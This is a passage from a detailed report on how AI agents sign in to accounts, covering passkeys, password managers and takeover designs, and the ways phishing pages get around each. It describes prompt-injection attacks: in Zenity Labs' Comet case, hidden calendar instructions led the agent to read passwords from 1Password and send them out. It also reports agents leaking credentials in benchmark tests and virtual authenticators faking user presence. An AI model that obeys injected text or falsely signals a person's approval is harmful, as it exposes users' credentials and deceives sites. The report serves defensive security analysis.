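Password login is a simpler problem that probably matters more than any of these. If the bank still accepts a password, the attacker can build a fake page that leaves out the passkey option, collects the password and the code, and relays them to the bank as before. The attacker then gets into the account without compromising the passkey.

Adding a passkey does not by itself remove the older login and recovery methods. According to OpenAI's help page *Advanced Account Security*, a ChatGPT account with standard settings can have passkeys while still allowing password login, emailed and texted codes, and recovery by email.

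Genuine sites sometimes ask for a password from customers who normally use a passkey, so the request might make a customer wonder but doesn't prove that the page is fake. When one of Olshtein's attacks failed against a GitHub account, GitHub's real login page displayed a message that the passkey had not worked and asked for the password instead, and a phisher can copy that message.

The attacker may also be able to make the genuine site offer the weaker method, which is called a downgrade attack. W3C's specification lets a site check which passkey features the browser supports and adapt its login page. In a relay, the bank communicates with the attacker's software, which could report that it supports none. A bank that wants to serve customers with old browsers would then offer a password.

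An attacker with code in the user's browser can also target the login step. SC Media's *WebAuthn API hijack could enable passkey login bypass* reports that SquareX's technique can force a site back to password login. This matters for users who created their passkeys before the attacker arrived. Replacing the registration step does not affect an existing passkey, but making the login step fail may push the user towards the password.

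An agent could be especially easy to downgrade from a passkey to a password. It has a task to finish, and in LoginTrap most agents accepted a page's claim that they needed to log in. None of the tests in the previous section involved passkeys, so we don't know how often an agent would switch to a password after a passkey failed. But if the agent still has the password, there is no reason to expect that adding a passkey would reduce the leak rates.

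Account recovery gives attackers the same opening, because it is another way to log in. The attacker claims to have lost the passkey, and the bank emails a code to the customer. The fake page then asks for that code under some pretext, or the attacker reads it in the customer's email account if they have already phished that too. An agent sorting the inbox might fetch the code for the fake page on its own. An account is therefore only as hard to phish as the weakest login method the site accepts, including recovery.

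### An account without the fallbacks

Some services let users turn off the weaker methods. OpenAI announced such a setting for ChatGPT accounts in *Introducing Advanced Account Security* (30 April 2026). It is optional for most people and aimed at those at higher risk, such as journalists and elected officials. Since 1 June, OpenAI has required it for individuals who use its most capable cybersecurity models through a programme for verified defenders.

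To enrol, a user needs at least two passkeys or physical security keys, one of which must work across devices. OpenAI then disables password login, as well as login codes and account recovery by email or text message. Its support staff cannot reset a password or add a new login method, so an attacker gains little by impersonating the user to them. However, a user who loses every login method may lose the account permanently.

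Recovery now depends on backup passkeys, security keys and a set of recovery keys that the user saves during enrolment. Each recovery key works once. After someone enters one, OpenAI waits 48 hours before unlocking the account.

A recovery key is still a bearer secret, so a phisher can collect it through a fake page. The delay prevents an immediate relay and gives the owner time to notice. Under the strict test, however, a thoroughly deceived user hands over the recovery key, suspects nothing for two days and loses the account. The user can also turn the setting off, which brings back passwords, codes and email recovery. OpenAI has made phishing much harder here and has completely blocked the ordinary fake login page, but an attacker can still take over an account through recovery.

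The setting also covers only the login to ChatGPT. That account is worth protecting because it may be connected to many of the user's other tools, but the setting doesn't affect the sites an agent visits. For example, a customer can add a passkey at a bank, but only the bank can stop accepting passwords.

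## Can an agent sign in with a passkey, and whose approval does it need?

Suppose the bank in the earlier example has stopped accepting passwords, and the customer asks an agent to check the balance. The agent can open the login page and click the passkey button, but the authenticator then waits for the customer to approve. Whether the agent can sign in depends on what counts as approval and who can give it.

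### Presence and verification

W3C distinguishes between a test of user presence and user verification. Anyone can pass a test of user presence by interacting with the authenticator, typically by touching it. User verification is stricter because the authenticator must check a fingerprint, face, PIN or password before it uses the private key.

The authenticator records each result as one bit in the byte of flags that it signs at every login. The server must reject the login if the presence bit is not set, but it checks the verification bit only if it required verification. Sites can mark verification as required, preferred or discouraged. The default is preferred, which lets a login succeed without verification.

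The verification bit does not identify a particular person, so the bank cannot use it to tell apart two people who know the same PIN or have both enrolled a fingerprint on a shared tablet.

Neither bit proves that anyone understood the request. W3C defines user consent as agreement that "encompasses reading and understanding prompts", but someone who touches the sensor just to dismiss a prompt sets the same bits as someone who read it. White (2026) writes in *Authentication does not equal authorization* that a passkey confirms who logged in but not what they intended.

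The bits are also only as trustworthy as the authenticator that sets them. When a user registers a passkey, the site can ask for attestation, a signed statement of the authenticator's make and model, and use it to decide whether to trust the authenticator. W3C also lets sites accept passkeys without attestation, but those sites have no cryptographic proof of what kind of authenticator created the passkey.

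### The claim that agents cannot use passkeys

Delitz (2025), in *AI Agents Authentication*, an article for the passkey company Corbado, calls direct use of passkeys by agents "technically impossible by design". A passkey login opens an operating system prompt outside the web page. According to Delitz, an agent running on a server cannot trigger that prompt, fake a fingerprint or enter a PIN. Delitz adds that agents should not be able to do this, because the user's gesture is the evidence that the owner agreed to this login at this moment.

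How well the claim holds up depends on where the agent runs and what software holds the key.

### An agent in the user's own browser

If the agent works in the customer's own browser, it can trigger the prompt by clicking the bank's passkey button, but it cannot supply the fingerprint. Once the customer touches the sensor, the bank accepts the signature and the agent carries on in the signed-in browser. The agent gets access to the account without ever having the private key, and the user-presence and user-verification bits in the signed response are both accurate.

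The customer may still know very little about what they approved. The prompt shows bank.example but not why the agent is logging in. If a malicious page has steered the agent to the real bank for some other purpose, the prompt looks the same.

A PIN may be a weaker barrier than a fingerprint when an agent controls the whole desktop. An agent that had the PIN could type it if the operating system accepted simulated keystrokes in the PIN prompt. Delitz assumes that the operating system would not accept them.

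### A prompt the agent can click

Some password managers store passkeys and show their prompts through a browser extension. If the extension is unlocked and requires only a click inside the page, an agent might provide it. The extension might then report that a user was present when only the agent was.

When Claude fills in passwords, 1Password's extension removes its own suggestions and notifications from any tab the agent is controlling, so the agent has to go through the approval in the desktop app. The same precaution would make sense for passkeys. An approval window that the agent cannot reach keeps a person involved, whereas the agent may be able to approve a prompt drawn on the page by itself.

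### A browser in a data centre

A cloud browser cannot access the fingerprint sensor or security key in the user's home. *What are passkeys for AI agents*, by Notte, which sells cloud browsers, explains that a fresh cloud browser has no stable device to which the user's passkey is bound. Creating a new passkey for each session would not solve this, since the agent would first need another way to log in.

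Scanning a QR code with a phone shouldn't work either, because the proximity check should fail when the browser runs in a data centre and the customer's phone is elsewhere.

The provider could instead forward the bank's request to the customer's device over the internet. W3C warns that such designs can let a user be tricked into approving a malicious request that someone else started remotely. It also warns that if a third party carries messages between the browser and the authenticator, the browser has to trust that party to enforce the limits on where each passkey works. If the third party fails to enforce them, a fake site could obtain a signature meant for the bank.

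A passkey can also be kept on a server. W3C's definition of an authenticator allows this, and a cloud service already signs with Google's synced passkeys. So a cloud browser could have access to a passkey, but its provider would still have to decide how the customer approves each use.

### A software authenticator for the agent

W3C's WebAuthn standard describes a way to log in without a person. It defines virtual authenticators, which are software authenticators that a program can add to a browser so that developers can test websites automatically. The isUserConsenting setting determines the result of every presence test and is true by default. The isUserVerified setting is false by default, but once a program sets it to true, verification always succeeds. The signed flags then indicate that a user was present and verified, even if nobody was there.

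Chromium, the open-source project that Chrome is based on, has similar commands, and in its version both checks succeed by default. Scrapfly, which sells cloud browsers, documents the same commands for its customers. Authsignal's *How to automate passkey testing with Playwright* uses a virtual authenticator to register a passkey, sign out and sign in again on a machine with no fingerprint sensor and nobody to tap a key.

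Some developers are already giving these tools to agents. In May 2026, the GitHub user o-az published *WebAuthn Passkey Authentication via CDP*, which includes instructions and a script that let an agent sign up for and sign in to web apps with a virtual authenticator. In *Support enabling WebAuthn for passkey authentication with a virtual authenticator*, another user, tobeycodes, asked for the feature in a browser tool for agents so that they could test passkey logins. The request's sample code sets verification to succeed.

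A virtual authenticator does not come with the customer's existing passkey, so someone has to import that passkey's private key or sign in to the account and register a second passkey for the agent. A separate passkey is better because the bank can delete it without affecting the customer's own. A bank that requires attestation from approved hardware can refuse the agent's passkey, but a site that doesn't ask for attestation may have no reason to.

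Delitz's claim is therefore too broad. An agent cannot use a passkey guarded by the customer's hardware unless the customer completes the gesture, but it can use one held in software that needs no gesture. The argument that agents shouldn't sign in without a gesture is stronger, because W3C requires a presence test at every login. If a virtual authenticator that always passes this test is used outside testing, it gives the bank a false signed statement that a person took part.

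### What a lookalike site gets

None of these arrangements lets the fake page at https://bank.example.login-check.example log in to the bank, as long as the browser works correctly. The browser still compares the page's domain with the requested RP ID, and the authenticator, even a virtual one, still discards every passkey registered for a different RP ID. The login fails before it needs approval, whether that would have come from a fingerprint, an agent's click or a setting.

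A passkey can protect an agent from a lookalike site without involving a person. This matters for unattended tasks, because requiring a fingerprint would mean someone had to be present. But a bank can't rely on a signature made this way as evidence that its customer was there.

Virtual authenticators introduce a new way for the key to leak. One of W3C's automation commands returns all the credentials in a virtual authenticator, including the private keys. If the agent can run that command, its passkey becomes a bearer secret, which anyone who obtains it can use, and a prompt injection could get the agent to paste the key into a web form. An agent's passkey should be kept in software that signs for the agent without revealing the key.

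### What current products support

Product documents contain little evidence that agents on sale today can log in with passkeys. 1Password's security document for its Claude integration lists login items, including one-time codes, but does not mention passkeys.

*ChatGPT Atlas Passkeys Support* (Delitz, 2025), a second-hand account, reports that as of January 2026, OpenAI's Atlas browser supported passkeys from Apple's iCloud Keychain, passkeys stored on the device, QR-code logins and physical security keys. This shows that a person can use a passkey in Atlas, but not that the ChatGPT agent may start a passkey login there or finish one without help.

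Scrapfly's documentation covers commands designed for testing, which is some way short of a service that manages passkeys for customers' real accounts.

### Delegating access with a token

The customer can also sign in personally and give the agent limited access. Delitz recommends this approach, using OAuth, a standard that lets one service grant another access to an account without sharing the password. In an example with GitHub, the process works like this:

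1. The agent's software opens GitHub's authorisation page in the user's browser.

2. The user signs in with a passkey. A fake GitHub page would fail at this point.

3. GitHub lists the permissions the agent wants, such as reading the user's profile, and the user approves or refuses.

4. GitHub sends the browser back to the agent's software with a temporary code that works once.

5. The software exchanges the code for an access token. It attaches this token to each request it makes through GitHub's programming interface, and GitHub allows only what the user approved.

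The passkey stays with the user throughout. Delitz describes the login in step 2 as OAuth's historical weak point, because attackers could steal the password on a fake page and then approve any access they wanted.

The token is usually a bearer secret, so anyone who steals it can use it, but only within its permissions and until it expires or the user revokes it. Losing it is much less harmful than losing a password. However, the passkey doesn't help the user make the decision in step 3. A malicious app can request broad permissions on the real GitHub site, and a user who approves without reading will grant them.

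Delegation also requires the site to offer suitable permissions and an interface for using them. If the bank cannot issue a token that only allows reading the balance, the agent has to click through the website in a fully signed-in session.

For riskier actions, such as deleting a code repository or transferring money, Delitz suggests asking the user for a fresh passkey login before issuing a more powerful token. TwoGenIdentity's *Passkeys 360°* describes a commercial version. When an agent tries to disable a security policy, the user taps a security key, and the company's identity provider issues a token for that action. TwoGenIdentity says the signature is bound to the exact operation. That could stop an attacker from reusing the signature for something else, but if the security key has no screen, the user still has to trust the software that describes the operation.

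### The FIDO Alliance's work on agents

On 28 April 2026, the FIDO Alliance (2026), the industry body that promotes passkeys, announced a working group on agent authentication. Its chairs come from CVS Health, Google and OpenAI, and its vice-chairs from Amazon, Google and Okta. Shikiar, the alliance's chief executive, says existing login systems were built for a human at the keyboard.

The alliance wants users to be able to authorise an agent's actions through a phishing-resistant method, and services to be able to verify that an agent is acting for an authenticated user and within set limits. Its payments group, chaired by members from Mastercard and Visa, is working on purchases by agents. The group is starting from two existing designs, Google's Agent Payments Protocol and Mastercard's Verifiable Intent, which Google helped develop.

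This work is at an early stage. The April announcement said only that it had begun. FIDO Alliance's *Standards for Trusted Agentic Interactions* describes technical extensions, profiles and best practices that the authentication group is still developing. On 3 September, *Anthropic pushes Claude deeper into agentic commerce as identity standards evolve* (McConvey, 2026) still described the identity and payment frameworks as work in progress.

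Some members expect agents to use passkeys as well as tokens. Dashlane, a password manager company, says in a statement accompanying the announcement that it has been working on a secure way for agents to use passkeys through confidential computing, which processes data in protected hardware. The statement doesn't include a release date or an explanation of how a user would approve each login.

The authentication group also plans to distinguish clearly between actions that a user starts and actions that an agent starts. WebAuthn's two bits can indicate that a user was present or verified, but not that an agent was acting alone with the user's permission. A bank would need that information to let agents check balances but not move money.

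## Does a password manager's domain matching keep passwords from a deceived agent?

Most people still have accounts that accept passwords. For these accounts, a password manager's domain matching can at least restrict where each password goes. If an agent mistakes a lookalike page for the bank's site and asks for the password there, the manager can withhold it because the domain doesn't match.

The protection depends on how loosely the manager defines a match, and on whether the agent can get the password some other way.

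### What counts as a match

By default, 1Password suggests a saved login on any site with the same registrable domain, which is a public suffix, such as .com or .co.uk, plus the one name in front of it. 1Password looks up the suffixes in the Public Suffix List, because comparing only the last two parts of an address would treat every company under .co.uk as one site. For example, it suggests a login saved at https://appleid.apple.com on apple.com and developer.apple.com. It also suggests that login on icloud.com, because it keeps extra rules for sites that belong to the same organisation.

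For any saved address, users can choose a stricter rule that requires the same host and port. This rule treats apple.com and www.apple.com as different sites, so a user who signs in on both has to save both addresses.

Suppose the customer has saved the bank login at https://bank.example. The two rules give these results:

| Page the agent has open | Whole domain (default) | Exact host |
|---|---|---|
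| https://bank.example/login | offered | offered |
| https://bank.example.login-check.example | not offered | not offered |
| https://old-offer.bank.example | offered | not offered |

Both rules reject the lookalike because its registrable domain is login-check.example. Only the default rule accepts the subdomain, so if an attacker has taken over that forgotten page, the default rule lets the manager fill the bank password there.

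The bank could reject a passkey login from that page by checking its origin, but it can't tell where a password was filled in.

The rules can also ignore the difference between http and https. Bitwarden, another password manager, by default offers a login saved for an https site on the http version as well, according to its help page *Using URIs*. The browser extension warns the user before filling the login there, but the warning helps only if whoever sees it stops. Agents in CredLeakBench did worst on unencrypted pages at the right host. Bitwarden's "exact" option compares the complete address, so it rejects the http page, but it also rejects the genuine login page if anything after the host changes.

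Bitwarden lets advanced users write their own matching patterns, and its help page gives an example of one that matches too much. The pattern is intended for secure addresses ending in google.com, but it also matches https://malicious-site.com?q=google.com, because anyone can add "google.com" to the end of their own address.

Embedded frames need a separate rule. A web page can display another page, with its own origin, inside a frame. An advertisement on the bank's site could therefore contain someone else's login form while the address bar correctly shows bank.example. 1Password does not fill a login in a frame whose origin doesn't match the saved address. As a result, it sometimes fills genuine framed login forms only partly, or not at all.

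### How 1Password fills a login for Claude

In agentic autofill, a password manager fills in a login for an agent without showing it the secret. 1Password first offered this in October 2025 (Wang, 2025, *Closing the credential risk gap for AI agents using a browser*). That version works with Browserbase, a company that runs cloud browsers for agents. A copy of the 1Password extension runs in the remote browser, and the user approves each login from their own device.

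In August 2026, 1Password launched a version for Claude that works in the user's own browser on a Mac. 1Password describes the following process:

1. Pairing: the Claude desktop app asks to connect to the 1Password desktop app. 1Password checks the app's code signature, its own list of approved partner apps, and that Anthropic's Apple developer team published the app. The user then confirms the connection.

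2. Session keys: Claude registers each new agent session, and 1Password issues cryptographic keys for it. Every later request must prove that it comes from a session holding those keys. Another browser extension can't pose as Claude, and one session can't use logins approved for another.

3. Request: at a login page, the agent describes what it wants to do, such as sign in to bank.example, and can add a reason. 1Password treats all of this as an untrusted claim. It uses the claim only to search for matching logins and displays it as plain text, so a malicious request can't imitate 1Password's own buttons or release a password by itself.

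4. Approval: the 1Password app shows the user the request with the matching login already selected. The user can approve it, pick a different login, add others or refuse. Approval releases only the selected logins, and only to that session.

5. Delivery: the app sends the login to the browser extension over an end-to-end encrypted channel. The extension keeps it encrypted in memory and deletes it when the agent finishes the task, when the browser closes, or after nine hours at most.

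6. Filling: Claude stops reading the page. The extension compares the page's address with the websites saved in the login and fills the form only if they match.

7. Submission: the extension submits the form and checks that the submission happened. Claude then starts reading again, by which time the password has left the page.

8. Clearing: if the submission fails, the extension empties every field it filled before Claude resumes.

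1Password says the integration does not yet support passkeys.

In the strict test from earlier, the lookalike fools both Claude and the customer. Claude opens https://bank.example.login-check.example and asks to sign in to bank.example. The customer sees a request for the right bank with the right login selected, and approves it. The extension then finds that the page belongs to login-check.example and doesn't fill the form, so the attack fails.

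Comparing addresses stops the lookalike site, so the customer's approval adds nothing there. Approval is useful on genuine sites, where the addresses match but a malicious page may have led the agent to sign in for a purpose the customer never intended.

### Hiding the password and choosing where it goes

1Password's design is meant to hide the password from the model and to fill it in only on a matching page. Neither protection is enough by itself to stop phishing. Even a password the model never sees could be filled into an attacker's form if the page weren't checked.

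When an agent uses a password manager's ordinary autofill by clicking the suggestion in the page, the manager fills the password only on the right site. But the agent may then be able to read the password from the form, and a page it visits later could persuade it to reveal the password.

In the process above, the address check controls where the password goes, and the pause, immediate submission and clearing keep the password from the model. The pause is the weaker protection because it depends on Claude's software to stop reading the page. 1Password verifies the Claude app when the two are paired, but after that it relies on the app to work as agreed.

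### Chrome can remember the permission

Google's Chrome browser has a similar feature. When the Gemini model carries out tasks in the user's browser through auto browse, Google Password Manager can sign in for it. Parker (2025), in *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome*, says that the model has no direct access to stored passwords and that Chrome asks the user to confirm before the password manager signs in.

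A user's permission for an agent to sign in can outlast the task. According to Google's *Ask Gemini in Chrome to complete tasks for you with auto browse*, Chrome keeps a list of sites that the user has allowed Gemini to sign in to automatically, and each site stays listed until the user removes it. 1Password prompts the user for permission again in every new session.

A remembered permission shouldn't help a lookalike site, since the user gave it for a different site. Google's page doesn't explain how its password manager compares addresses, but according to 1Password's documentation, all password managers match logins to specific domains.

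The difference matters more on the genuine site. If a malicious page persuades the agent to visit a shop that the user has already approved, Chrome may sign the agent in without showing a prompt that could alert the user. Other checks in Chrome may stop the visit. Parker describes a separate model that has no access to the page's content and checks whether each new origin is relevant to the task. Chrome also asks the user before the agent visits any site on a fixed list of sensitive sites, such as those that handle banking transactions.

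### A wrong address in the vault

Domain matching trusts the saved address, so anyone who can change that address can change where the password goes.

The user might add the attacker's domain to the saved login themselves. 1Password's guide to the Claude integration advises users who don't see the right login to check that its saved website exactly matches the sign-in address and, if it doesn't, to edit the saved website and try again. This is reasonable advice when a company moves its login page. But a customer who follows it while Claude is at the lookalike bank site would save the attacker's domain with the bank login, and the next attempt to fill it would succeed.

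Editing a saved address takes several deliberate steps, and a customer in a hurry might well paste the password instead. But the strict test assumes that the user does whatever seems to help, which can include editing the address. With domain matching, a lookalike site can't get the password from the manager as long as the saved addresses are correct and nobody adds the attacker's. Passkeys don't have this weakness, because users can't edit the domain a passkey is bound to.

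1Password and Bitwarden also keep lists of equivalent domains, which carry the same risk from lapsed registrations as the related-domain lists for passkeys. Either company can remove an outdated entry from its list, and users can avoid the risk by choosing a stricter matching rule.

### Hostile code on the genuine site

Domain matching also doesn't stop a hostile script on the genuine page from reading a password as soon as the manager fills it in.

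*Passwords Are Meant to Be Secret* (Gautam, Yadav and colleagues, 2024) cites an analysis of login and other forms on 100,000 popular websites that found trackers collecting passwords on at least 2–3% of the pages, in many cases probably because the trackers were gathering everything they could. A later version of the work, *Passwords and FIDO2 Are Meant To Be Secret* (Gautam, Yadav and colleagues, 2025), mentions a 2024 attack on one popular library that put malicious code into more than 100,000 websites.

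Other browser extensions also pose a risk. Gautam and colleagues examined the permissions of 101,414 extensions from Chrome's store in 2022. They found 12,576 that could insert scripts into any page and 4,169 that could read the contents of any request the browser sends, including passwords. Probably only a small share of these are malicious, but an attacker who compromises a popular one gains its permissions.

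When 1Password fills a form for Claude, the agent stops reading the page, but the page's scripts keep running and can capture the password. Submitting the form immediately leaves them less time, though a script written to capture passwords needs very little. The same scripts would capture a password that a person typed or autofilled, so this risk is not specific to agents.

Matching whole domains by default makes the problem larger, because a flaw in any subdomain can then expose the password. 1Password once made a similar mistake with its own website. Its extension can sign users in to their vault on 1Password.com automatically, and it used to accept sign-in requests from any page on a 1Password domain, including some with marketing content hosted on outside platforms. 1Password says nobody had compromised these pages and the attack was hypothetical. It has since limited the feature to the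 pages that need it and added a check on its servers. A company can own a subdomain without controlling everything that runs there, which is a good reason to use the exact-host rule for a bank or email account.

### Clickjacking the password manager

Many password managers draw their suggestions inside the web page, where the page's scripts can alter them. In a clickjacking attack, the page makes the suggestion invisible and places it over something harmless, such as the button that dismisses a cookie notice. When the user tries to click the button, they unknowingly click the suggestion, which makes the manager fill in a login.

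Marek Tóth, a security researcher, demonstrated this against the browser extensions of 11 password managers in August 2025. The Hacker News (2025) reports that all 11 were vulnerable in some form. Tóth could steal a login from 10 of them with a single click, and in some cases the one-time code as well.

In these attacks, clickjacking removes the user's consent but leaves the address check in place. The Hacker News describes an attacker who only has to build a fake site, but a login will not fill on an unrelated site however the user clicks. 1Password's advisory points out that an attacker who tricks someone into filling a login can't read it without also compromising a site that matches the login. Tóth makes the same assumption when explaining how to steal logins. All 11 managers filled them on subdomains as well as the main domain, so the attacker would look for a script flaw on any of these.

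Clickjacking shouldn't work in a tab that Claude controls, because 1Password's menus don't appear there and a web page can't cover the desktop app's approval prompt.

There is no complete fix for clickjacking in ordinary browsing. CERT Coordination Center's *Multiple Password Managers Vulnerable to Clickjacking Attacks* (2025) concludes that websites, password managers and users must all act, and that none can remove the problem alone. 1Password tested several technical defences and found that attackers could bypass them or that they broke legitimate sites. In August 2025, it extended its confirmation prompts to more types of data but left them off by default for logins.

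### Passwords that the agent already has

A password manager can control only where it fills in a password itself. If the user has also typed the password into the chat, the agent can still enter it on any page, as the agents in CredLeakBench could.

Wang reports that users often give agents their credentials in advance. They do this to keep the task from stopping, because the agent would otherwise have to wait for a person when it reached a login page. The password may then remain in prompts and logs after the task is over.

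Setting up agentic autofill doesn't delete these copies, and the agent may also find a password in an old email or a shared document while working on something else. If the manager refuses to fill a lookalike site's form, an agent still trying to finish the task could enter a password from its context instead. None of the studies above measured how often agents do this, but a user can rule it out by changing any password that has appeared in a chat and keeping the new one only in the manager.

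### Reading passwords from the vault itself

Researchers at Zenity Labs, a security company, found a way to get passwords from an agent without a login form. Their *PerplexedBrowser* describes attacks on Comet, Perplexity's AI browser, which can use the 1Password extension.

The attacker sends the user a calendar invitation with instructions for the agent hidden below the meeting details. When the user asks Comet to deal with the invitation, the agent follows those instructions. It opens 1Password's website, where users can view their saved logins. If the 1Password extension is unlocked, it signs the agent in automatically. The agent then opens a login, reveals the password and reads it, as the user could. It sends the password to the attacker by opening a web address that contains it.

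Domain matching did not apply here because it only restricts where 1Password fills a password. Comet read the password on 1Password's genuine site, which displays passwords to whoever is signed in. Comet itself then sent the password to the attacker's site.

In a second attack, the agent changed the password of the 1Password account. The extension followed its rules and filled in the current password because the site was genuine. The agent also collected the Secret Key, a code that 1Password requires when someone signs in from a new device. The new password and the Secret Key together would give the attacker the entire vault. A second login factor on the 1Password account would have kept the attacker out, but it would not have prevented the first attack.

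An agent with this much access could presumably add the attacker's domain to a saved login, and the lookalike site would then pass domain matching. Zenity Labs did not need to try this because the agent could read the passwords directly.

Zenity Labs reported the attacks to both companies on 3 November 2025. 1Password concluded that they were not a vulnerability in its product, but it published an advisory on 30 January 2026 and gave users more control. In *Security advisory for AI-assisted browsing interactions with the 1Password browser extension*, Hall and Sen (2026) stress that autofill remained restricted to matching sites and that the extension can't export a whole vault at once. Both statements are true, but these limits would not have stopped the attacks.

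The advisory recommends turning off automatic sign-in to the 1Password website. Users can also require confirmation, in a window the agent cannot see, before the extension fills a login. Zenity Labs says the two settings together would have prevented the attacks. Both are optional, and automatic sign-in was still on by default when Zenity Labs published its findings. In its tests, the extension also stayed unlocked for up to eight hours.

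On 13 February, Perplexity improved its detection of prompt injection and tightened Comet's confirmation requirements for sensitive actions. Both changes make an attack less likely to succeed. Perplexity also let users block the agent from sites they choose. Blocking 1Password's site this way would have stopped the attack even if the agent had been deceived, but users have to add each site themselves.

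1Password's later Agentic Mode partly closes this gap by default. It starts automatically when Claude takes control of the browser, even if the user hasn't connected Claude to 1Password, and stops the extension from signing in to other sites. The Next Web's *1Password lets Claude log you into websites without ever seeing your passwords* reports that it supports other agents too, but does not say whether Comet is one of them. Agentic Mode should prevent the automatic sign-in that the attack used. It might not help if the user had already signed in to the 1Password website in the same browser, because the agent might then read the vault without the extension.

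### Keeping the real password out of the page

Gautam and colleagues propose a way to protect passwords from hostile scripts and extensions. Their design builds on an idea Stock and Johns published about ten years earlier. The password manager fills the form with a fake password, and the browser replaces it with the real one just before sending the form.

In the 2025 version, a login would work like this:

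1. The manager generates a random string and fills it into the password field. The page's scripts can read the string, but it is useless to them.

2. The user submits the form, and the browser prepares a request containing the fake password.

3. The manager checks that the request will go to the right origin over a secure connection, that the page is not inside a frame, and that the fake password is still in the field where the manager put it. It also makes sure that the password won't end up in the web address.

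4. If everything is in order, the manager gives the browser the real password. The browser repeats the most important checks and makes the replacement after the last point at which other extensions can read the request.

This design is stricter than ordinary domain matching because it checks where the form sends its data. Even on a matching page, a hostile script can redirect the form to the attacker's server. The attacker would then receive the fake password instead of the real one that ordinary autofill would have entered.

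An attacker who knows about the defence could try to use a script to get the password back from the genuine site. The script might redirect the form to a page on the same site that repeats what the visitor entered, for example in an error message saying that no such user exists. The browser would insert the real password, the site would display it, and the script would read it. Gautam and colleagues call this a reflection attack. Requiring the same field name blocks most versions of it. The manager can also store the exact address that normally receives the password and refuse any other.

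They built the design into Firefox and the Bitwarden extension, and their test scripts and extensions could no longer steal the password. They also compared the requests that modified and unmodified browsers sent to 573 login pages. The requests were identical on 554 of them (97%), so the design should work there without changes to the site. The other 19 sites process the password in the page before sending it, for instance by hashing it, and would process the fake one instead. Managers could use ordinary autofill on those sites. Replacing a password added about 0.44 seconds to a login.

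Gautam and colleagues don't discuss AI agents, but their design would also help keep passwords from them. An agent could keep reading the page while the manager filled in the form, because the field would never contain the real password. 1Password would no longer have to rely on Claude's software to stop reading at the right time. The design would not protect a password that the agent already knew or could read in the vault.

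The 2025 paper applies the same idea to passkeys. The browser hides the real passkey messages from the page and from other extensions. This stops attacks such as SquareX's, which register the attacker's key in place of the user's. Websites would have to change two or three lines of code.

Chrome has moved in the opposite direction before. It once let a site send a stored password without letting the site's scripts read it. Developers complained that they couldn't hash the password first or send it in the format they wanted. Chromium contributors proposed letting scripts read the password directly, partly because scripts could already read autofilled passwords from the page, and Chromium made the change.

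No browser is known to have adopted the new design. Gautam and colleagues asked several people who work on browsers, and all who replied were open to it but couldn't say when their teams would have time for it. Staff at one password manager were interested because malicious extensions are among their customers' main concerns. For now, they advise customers to allow no other extensions, which is difficult advice to follow for anyone whose agent is itself a browser extension.

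## What happens when the agent pauses for the user to type a password?

A password manager only helps if the agent can connect to it and the login is already saved. Otherwise the agent has to stop at the login page and let the user sign in, either directly in the agent's browser or through a form that passes the password to that browser.

Having the user type the password keeps it from the model, but doesn't establish who controls the page that receives it. The user has to judge that by looking at the page and relying on any checks the provider adds. If the browser runs on the provider's computer, the user's own password manager and passkeys may not be able to help.

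### From Operator to the cloud browser

OpenAI introduced takeover with Operator, an agent it released to some US subscribers on 23 January 2025. Operator used a remote browser, which it viewed through screenshots. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Operator* (2025), the company trained the model to ask the user to take over for logins, payment details and CAPTCHAs, the puzzles sites use to keep out bots. The user could also take over at any time.

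ChatGPT agent absorbed Operator in July 2025 and kept the same arrangement. OpenAI explains in *Introducing ChatGPT agent* (2025) that the model doesn't need the user's passwords and that "it's safer if it never sees" them. OpenAI's help page *ChatGPT agent* warns that when the user hands control back, the agent might have to restart its run or ask the user to take over again.

OpenAI has since withdrawn ChatGPT agent and directs users to ChatGPT Work, whose cloud browser began with a much stricter rule. According to the July 2026 version of OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT*, the browser worked only on public pages and accepted no credentials or password managers, and a task stopped if the site required a login. If the restriction worked as described, any login page, lookalike or genuine, would have ended the task.

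On 25 August 2026, OpenAI replaced this restriction with a sign-in form. OpenAI's *ChatGPT — Release Notes* (2026) suggests using the form for tasks such as filling out passport renewal forms and checking the cost of X-rays through an insurance portal, so people may well use it for accounts that hold sensitive data. The later version of OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT* also keeps manual takeover as a fallback. ChatGPT asks the user to operate the browser directly if it gets stuck, and it gives users a link to take control if they ask.

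MacStories needed both methods when it tried the feature. On an iPhone, the form worked for a site with a simple username and password, but Apple's affiliate dashboard required a manual takeover for a CAPTCHA. The feature didn't work in Safari on a Mac. Sometimes the cloud browser displayed a takeover prompt, but the interface was frozen or the login panel never appeared.

Google has two versions of takeover, one in Chrome's auto browse and one in Gemini Spark's remote browser. In auto browse, the user can click "Take over task" at any time. Gemini may also prompt the user to take over, for instance to finalise a financial transaction, accept terms of service or create an account. Gemini Spark, Google's agent for everyday tasks, originally had only a remote browser, but 9to5Google's *Gemini Spark can now use Chrome to auto browse* reports that it can now also use Chrome on the user's computer.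 Google's *Use Gemini Spark to manage your tasks and workflows in Gemini Apps* explains that a task in the remote browser stops at a login until the user takes over.

The companies describe these designs as follows:

| Product | What starts the pause at a login | What the company says it does not record | When the agent resumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | The model, which OpenAI trained to ask | Anything the user types; no screenshots | Not specified |
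| ChatGPT agent | The agent reaches a login and asks | Anything the user types; no screenshots | When the user returns control |
| Cloud browser, July 2026 | The task stops | Not applicable, since it accepts no credentials | It does not continue past the login |
| Cloud browser, since 25 August 2026 | ChatGPT reaches a supported sign-in page | Username and password, which the model also cannot see | After the user signs in |
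| Gemini in Chrome | Gemini asks, or the user clicks the button | Not specified | When the user clicks "Resume" or "Give back task" |
| Gemini Spark, remote browser | The site asks for a login | Not specified | After the user takes over and signs in |

Operator is the only design known to rely on the model's training to determine when to pause. Neither company explains whether its later designs use a model or a fixed software rule to recognise the login page.

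Failing to pause matters less if the agent doesn't have the password, because it then has nothing to type. But if the user has already pasted the password into the chat, an agent that fails to pause can type it into the fake page.

An unnecessary pause can be more dangerous than a missed one. In LoginTrap, a popup convinced agents that they had to sign in to continue. An agent that hands logins over to its user might respond to the same popup by asking the user to sign in. The request would then come from an assistant the user trusts, even though the attacker's page had prompted it.

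### What stays out of the model's memory

Takeover limits how many copies of a secret are stored. ChatGPT agent's screenshots stayed in the conversation history until the user deleted the conversation, and OpenAI then took up to 90 days to remove them from its systems. Authorised staff and service providers could view them for certain purposes, such as investigating abuse, and OpenAI could use them for training if the user's settings allowed it. Login pages usually mask the password, but they show the username and often the one-time code. The agent took no screenshots during takeover, which kept these details out of the history.

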